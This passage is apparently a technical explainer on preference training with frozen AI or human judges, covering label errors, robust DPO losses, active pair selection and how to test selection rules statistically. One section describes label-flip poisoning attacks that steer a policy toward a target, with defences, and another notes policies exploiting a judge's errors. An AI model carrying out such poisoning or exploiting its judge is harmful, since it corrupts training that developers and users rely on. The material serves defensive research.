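A frozen judge can still be useful if it is much stronger than the policy. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested this with Direct Nash Optimization, which trains in rounds on comparisons that include the policy's own responses. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the judge for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the policy kept 62% of its gain in win rate against GPT-4o, but only 45% against an older GPT-4. When Mistral Large judged for Mistral 7B, the policy kept 82% of its gain against GPT-4o and all of its gain against the older GPT-4. These judges had far broader training than a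 small model fitted to one dataset, so new responses were probably more familiar to them.

### When to collect new human labels

Whether a frozen judge is still safe to use depends on how accurate it is on the responses the policy writes now, not on a fixed number of training steps. If a judge agrees with people at a rate of $q$ and its errors are random, the average benefit of an update is roughly proportional to $2q-1$. By this measure, the labels from Meta's September 2024 reward model lost more than two thirds of their value when its accuracy fell from 72.5% to about 57%. Errors that the policy can exploit are worse than random ones, because training makes them more common.

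A developer can check for both problems with a small batch of human labels:

- To measure accuracy, take random pairs from the current policy and compare the judge's choices with a person's. Give the same pairs to a second person, since people also agree less as responses improve.
- To detect exploitation, pair the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version. If the judge favours the new version 70% of the time and people favour it 50% of the time, the apparent improvement isn't real.

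About 400 pairs are enough for each check, as they were for comparing two sources of responses. If either check fails, the developer should stop training against the judge, label some of the current responses and retrain it. Meta's experience with its December batch suggests that one batch can be enough.

The pairs for these checks should be chosen at random. A selection rule would fill the sample with unusual cases and give a misleading estimate of the judge's accuracy. People should also read some of the responses, because a judge can keep rewarding a policy that has collapsed, as Beaver did with Gemma-2B.

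### How a wrong label changes the gradient

New labels don't help if they are wrong. To see how an error enters training, let $z$ be the winner's features minus the loser's and let $m$ be the implicit reward margin in favour of the true winner. For a log-linear policy, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\text{correct label: } -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,z\qquad\qquad\text{flipped label: } +\beta\,\sigma(m)\,z$$

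Flipping a label changes the gradient by $\beta z$ regardless of what the policy has learned, because $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$. But the gradient from a correct label shrinks as training succeeds. At a margin of 3, one flipped label outweighs about 20 correct labels on similar pairs.

Random errors therefore limit how confident the policy becomes, but they rarely reverse what it learns. If annotators flip 10% of the labels on a group of similar pairs, the pushes from correct and flipped labels balance when $e^m=0.9/0.1$, at a margin $m$ of about 2.2. Systematic errors are more harmful because wrong labels can outnumber right ones on a particular kind of pair. During training, the loss on wrongly labeled pairs stays high while the loss on similar pairs falls.

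### What robust losses guarantee

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who flips up to $K$ of $N$ labels. Because the damage from each flip is known in advance, a developer can limit it without finding the flipped labels:

1. Compute $\beta\lVert z\rVert$ for every pair, which is the size of the change if its label is flipped.
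2. Remove the $K$ pairs with the highest scores.
3. Train with ordinary DPO on the rest.

For any choice of flips, the resulting gradient differs from that of DPO on the full, correct dataset by at most

$$B+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $B$ is the bias from removing good pairs and $\delta$ is the highest remaining score. Dividing this bound by a measure of how sharply the loss curves gives a limit on the error in the parameters that holds for any length of training. The proof requires a log-linear policy that stays within a limited region, and a $K$ at least as large as the true number of flips.

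The guarantee is meaningful when flips are rare. If an attacker flips 30% of the labels, the second term alone is $0.43\delta$. At the start of training, a correct pair contributes a gradient of half its score, so the error the guarantee allows is comparable to the whole signal from correct pairs.

In tests on 160,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels and measured the KL divergence from a policy trained on correct ones. When the flipped labels were on the highest-scoring pairs, trimming those pairs reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best case for the method, because it deletes every flipped label. Against an attacker steering the policy towards a chosen target, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118. Both policies in that comparison also used a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On other datasets, when the attacker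 flipped fewer labels, the defences sometimes did more harm than the attack.

For random errors, a loss called rDPO corrects for an assumed error rate $e$. If $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ is the DPO loss when the observed winner leads by $m$, rDPO uses

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m)-e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

This equals the loss on correct labels when averaged over random flips. The correction depends on knowing $e$ and on errors being equally likely for every pair. Afzali and colleagues' experiments give little reason to use it on ordinary human labels. Across three datasets, rDPO averaged 73.5% and DPO 73.7% with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a 13-billion-parameter OPT model, rDPO averaged 56.3% and DPO 58.4%.

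Wu and colleagues take a different approach, a distributionally robust loss, which prepares for the worst labels within some distance of the observed ones. They use rankings of several responses and minimize

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\ell$$

The worst ranking is the reverse of the policy's own, so sorting the responses finds it. For a pair, a larger margin stops lowering this loss once $e^m=(1-\rho)/\rho$, which is a margin of 2.9 for $\rho=0.05$. The loss therefore makes the policy less confident, whereas rDPO makes it more confident to compensate for flipped labels.

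For a fixed dataset and a log-linear policy, the loss is convex, and training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loss after a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. In online training, the policy also determines which responses it trains on, and the loss is no longer convex. The theorem then guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes bring little improvement. Neither result guarantees a good policy if the judge is biased.

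The researchers corrupted the training labels in UltraFeedback and measured how well each trained model ranked responses on correct data. The scores are Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order. The robust loss uses $\rho=0.05$.

| Training labels | Qwen3-8B: DPO | Qwen3-8B: ranking loss | Qwen3-8B: robust ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
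| Closest two responses swapped in every ranking | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong top response in 40% of rankings | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong top response in every ranking | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Mistakes about nearly equal responses did little harm, even when every ranking contained one. The robust loss helped most in the last row, but no method worked well there, and two robust versions of pairwise DPO did worse than plain DPO. In online training, the best setting for Qwen3-0.6B raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 5.9% to 10.5%. The same setting gave Qwen3-8B a win rate of 24.2%, slightly below its SFT model's 24.6%, while a larger $\rho$ gave 28.9%. A developer would have to tune $\rho$ using reliable labels.

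### Whether active selection concentrates errors

A wrong label can do more harm in a selected dataset than in a random one. Early in a greedy optimal design, when the information matrix contains little, the unweighted rule picks the pairs with the largest $\lVert z\rVert$. Yang and colleagues' defence removes these same pairs, because flipping their labels does the most damage.

Another problem with rules that look for the policy's confident mistakes is that many of the apparent mistakes can be labelling errors. Suppose the policy is right about 95% of its most confident pairs and annotators make random errors on 10% of all pairs. A label contradicts the policy when exactly one of them is wrong. Among the confident pairs, the policy alone is wrong in 4.5% and the annotator alone in 9.5%, so about two thirds of the apparent mistakes are labelling errors, and DPO gives these errors its largest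 weights. On pairs where the policy is right only 70% of the time, about a fifth of the contradictions would be labelling errors.

Selecting close calls probably produces more wrong labels, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that each wrong label does less harm. For DPO, though, avoiding doubtful labels may be better. When Afzali and colleagues trained on only the 30% of pairs about which the weak teacher was most confident, the policies scored 70.0% and 66.9% on average for two model families, compared with 65.7% and 60.4% when they used human labels on all the pairs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each policy is scored against its own baseline, an SFT model trained on the winners chosen by the same labels.

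A developer can check whether a selection rule tends to pick mislabeled pairs by having a second annotator relabel 200 selected pairs and 200 random ones. If the annotators disagree much more often on the selected pairs, it makes sense to pay for second opinions on contradictory labels before training on them.

### Reusing pairs chosen for another model

Labels often outlast the model used to select them, and they may not suit the next model. Lin and colleagues saw this with two versions of Gemma.

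Researchers tested this kind of transfer well before preference training became common. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) describes the basic experiment, which trains a successor model on data another model selected and compares it with the same successor trained on data it selected itself or on random data. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) ran such tests with several pretrained language models. On most datasets, the benefit of selection carried over to some models but not to others, and a mismatch between models can make selected data worse than random data.

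The problem may lie partly in the selection rules. *Towards Understanding the Behaviors of Optimal Deep Active Learning Algorithms* (2021) searched for nearly ideal labelling orders for four very different architectures. These orders transferred between architectures better than those from a common uncertainty rule, even though the orders for different architectures shared fewer examples. Evidently, many different sets of examples can be useful to every model. None of these three papers used preference labels, and in that setting changing the model also changes which responses are on-policy.

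In a closer test, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs built from the responses of aya-3B, a smaller model. Training on all seven languages together gained 0.2 points on average, compared with 0.4 for pairs built from EuroLLM's own responses. EuroLLM's own pairs did better in five of the seven languages. The 0.2-point difference is small, though the researchers describe it as a sharp contrast. The two setups also differed in both the model that wrote the responses and the pairs available to choose from.

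The rule used to select pairs probably affects how well they transfer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports consistent gains across different sources of prompts. Its rules use a separate reward ensemble rather than the policy's own margins, so they depend less on any one policy. Pairs chosen for a small implicit margin are more likely to go out of date, because a later policy may already rank them correctly. A developer who expects to change models should label a random part of each batch and keep the unselected responses, so that new pairs can be selected from them for the next model.

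## Testing whether selection beat random choice

The random pairs in each batch can also serve as a control group for the selection rule. The basic test trains one policy on selected pairs and another on random pairs, then compares them. The comparison is fair only if the two policies differ in nothing else:

1. Generate one pool of candidate pairs from one set of prompts. If the policies write new responses during training, their pools will drift apart, so give both the same number of candidates per prompt.
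2. Take equal numbers of pairs from the pool, one set chosen by the rule and the other at random. Count every label the rule needs, including those used to tune it.
3. Mix the two sets before sending them out, so that the same annotators label both without knowing which is which.
4. Train both policies from the same starting model for the same number of steps, and try equally many training settings for each.
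5. Repeat the whole procedure several times with different random seeds.
6. Compare the policies on new prompts, using people or a judge that supplied none of the training labels.
7. Run both policies on standard benchmarks and read some of their responses, in case one has lost general ability.

Tuning a selection rule more than the random baseline can make the rule look better than random choice when it isn't. Suppose win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Someone who tries ten settings for the selection rule and reports the best run will overstate the rule's win rate by about 3 points on average, even if the settings make no difference. Running the chosen settings again with new seeds removes this bias.

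Using the same judge for training and evaluation is also unfair to the random-choice control, because a model trained on pairs whose labels carry more information will learn the judge's quirks faster too.

Training the random control with several different numbers of labels also helps show how many labels selection saves. A 3-point gain could mean needing 5% fewer labels or half as many, depending on how quickly random selection improves as labels are added.

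### How much of a difference is noise

If a policy wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 prompts and a win rate near 50%, that is 1.6 percentage points. When two policies are tested on separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is $\sqrt2$ times as large, or 2.2 points. An advantage of 2 points could therefore easily be due to chance, since two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in more than a third of such tests.

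Testing both policies on the same prompts reduces the noise, because some prompts are easy for both and others hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two policies' results across prompts. A correlation of 0.5 brings the standard error down from 2.2 to 1.6 points. In that case the policies get different results on about 250 of the 1,000 prompts, and only those prompts matter. If the policy trained on selected pairs wins 135 of them and the other wins 115, the difference is 2 points, which could still easily be chance.

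A developer would need about 9,800 prompts for each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference at the 5% significance level. If both policies answered the same prompts and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 4,900 prompts would be enough. Miller calculates that about 1,000 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference, but that example assumes no randomness in the answers.

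Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that in paired comparisons, variation in a model's answers to the same question typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or averaging. Either technique alone lowers this to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

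Averaging a judge's preference probabilities instead of counting wins also removes some noise. Asghari and colleagues did this with their simulator over 1,000 prompts. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error of a win rate would be 0.9 percentage points instead of 1.6.

All these formulas assume independent prompts. Several turns from one conversation, or several versions of one question, carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If so, the true error behind a reported 1.6 points would be between 2.7 and 4 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*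 (2026) found that many gaps between neighbouring models on two public leaderboards were too small for the benchmark to detect.

### Why one training run isn't enough

With enough prompts, a developer can establish that one policy is better than another. That still doesn't show that the selection rule made it better, because a second run with the same rule might have produced a worse policy. If the win rate has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, and each method gets $r$ runs, the standard error of the difference between methods is roughly

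$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}^2+\frac{2s^2}{r}}$$

The following figures assume that $s$ is 3 points and the correlation across prompts is 0.5:

| Runs per method | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 2.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |

If selection and random choice get only one run each, testing on ten times as many prompts hardly helps show which is better. More runs don't make up for having few prompts either. Wang points out that repeated runs on the same prompts can't show how much the result depends on those prompts.

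Real runs can vary much more than this. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, the average win rate was 75.9% for active selection and 54.9% for random selection. But the standard deviations were about 20 points, so with three runs per method, the 21-point difference has a standard error of 16. With that few runs, a difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96. Their results with GPT-5 judges are clearer. Active selection lost six of those comparisons, and in four of them the difference was more than three standard errors. The other two, for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2B on harmlessness, could be chance.

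Each repeat of an experiment should rerun the selection step. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, repeating only the reward-model training on a fixed dataset gave a standard deviation of 0.011 on RewardBench 2, and repeating DRTS's selection as well gave 0.025. The researchers treated differences of 0.02 as significant, which is too low a threshold for comparing single runs of a method that varies this much. Their main DPO gains were several times larger than the variation between runs, so they don't depend on the threshold.

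### Who supplied the labels

A well-run test can still give the wrong answer for human annotators if its labels came from a model. In the main comparisons with random selection, labels came from these sources:

| Study | Source of labels | Measure of success | Selection compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People, collected earlier | Predicting human labels | No significant difference |
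| Melo and colleagues | People, collected earlier | Predicting human labels | 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries |
| Zhao and Jun | People, collected earlier | Human labels and two reward models | Better |
| Liu and colleagues | People, collected earlier | Human ratings | 0.4–1.0 points better out of 100 |
| Belakaria and colleagues | People, collected earlier | GPT-4o | Up to 5 points better |
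| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1–6 points better |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward model | Same reward model | Usually better |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same simulator | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | Same judge | Worse in 17 of 27 cases |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Qwen 3 judge | Separate benchmarks | Over twice the DPO gain for the best rules |

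Selection sometimes beat random choice with human labels and sometimes with model-supplied labels, so the source of the labels doesn't explain all the disagreement between studies. But four of the five studies with model-supplied labels used the same model to supply the labels and score the results. The largest gains also came with model-supplied labels. Among the studies with human labels, only Belakaria and colleagues trained a policy on the selected pairs.

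Asghari and colleagues' simulator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it is easier to learn from than people are. Judges also disagree with people. For example, the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with human annotators on only 62.7% of comparisons from AlpacaEval.

None of the studies in the table had annotators label the selected pairs during training. Christiano and colleagues used human annotators during training in 2017, but their comparison with random selection used simulated labels. Anthropic's and Meta's experiments with annotators during training tested newer responses and prompts, not selection rules. Labels collected earlier reflect people's disagreements, but they can't show whether selected pairs take longer to judge or how annotators cope with a whole batch of difficult pairs.

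### When crowd labels removed the advantage

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tried the same selection methods on simulated and human labels. Their 12 tasks involve controlling simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and an object moving through a maze. Each label marks which of two short stretches of behaviour is better.

The PreferenceEKF method estimates the uncertainty of a small neural reward model. It represents the network's weights by 200 numbers and tracks a mean and covariance for those instead of for every weight. After each label, it updates both with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. It can then sample many plausible reward models and choose the pair whose label should provide the most information, as BALD does.

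Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of estimating uncertainty. Each method started with 8 labels and collected 60 more, either at random or by expected information. With simulated labels and 12 runs per task, active selection changed the average quality of predictions over the course of learning as follows:

| Uncertainty method | Active minus random | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
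| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | <0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | +0.03 | <0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (randomly disabling parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The scores measure how much probability the reward model gave to the correct labels, on a logarithmic scale. Selection helped the ensemble most, but active PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble. PreferenceEKF gained only 0.01 from selection, so even with randomly chosen pairs it scored about 0.04 higher than the active ensemble. A developer should therefore compare a selection rule with the best available method using randomly chosen pairs, and not only with a random version of the same method.

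Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated labels with crowdsourced ones that Yuan and colleagues had published in 2023. Over five runs per task, none of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd's preferences varied too much for methods designed to learn from one annotator.

This result is a useful warning about simulated labels, but it doesn't show that selection generally fails with human labels. None of the methods predicted the crowd's labels well, so their uncertainty estimates may have been too poor to guide selection. The reward models were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the tasks didn't involve language.

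The paper's results also show why the test should include a trained policy. In the main experiments, the five active methods produced reward models that differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences, but policies trained on those reward models performed about equally well.

### Whether the saving covers the cost

Suppose a test shows that 7,000 selected labels are as good as 10,000 random ones. At $3 per label, selection saves $9,000 on labelling, but it has costs of its own. All the figures in this example are illustrative:

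| Cost | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Labels at $3 each | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| Six extra responses per prompt at 2 cents each | $0 | $840 |
| Scoring the candidates | $0 | $160 |
| Setting up the rule and waiting between rounds | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $27,000 |

The net saving is $3,000. If the rule needed 9,000 labels instead of 7,000, it would save only $3,000 on labelling, less than the cost of setup and delay. With a judge that costs a cent per label, the original reduction of 3,000 labels would save just $30, so selection would be worthwhile only if it produced a better policy. The cost of extra responses also depends on the method and is substantial for *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which uses 30 responses per prompt.

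The calculation assumes that selected pairs take no longer to judge than random ones. If annotators charge by the hour, the $3,000 saving disappears once the average selected label costs $3.43, or 14% more. For a five-minute comparison, that is an extra 43 seconds. Selecting for close calls could easily add that much.

A full live test would cost far more than this project could save. Three repeats with new labels each time would need 51,000 labels, which would cost $153,000. Having people compare the two policies' responses on 4,900 prompts would add about $15,000. A developer who already has a large set of human labels can test a selection rule much more cheaply by hiding the labels and revealing only those the rule selects, as Gleave and Irving did. The developer could then spend $1,200 to send 200 selected and 200 random pairs to annotators and see whether the selected pairs take much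 longer to judge.
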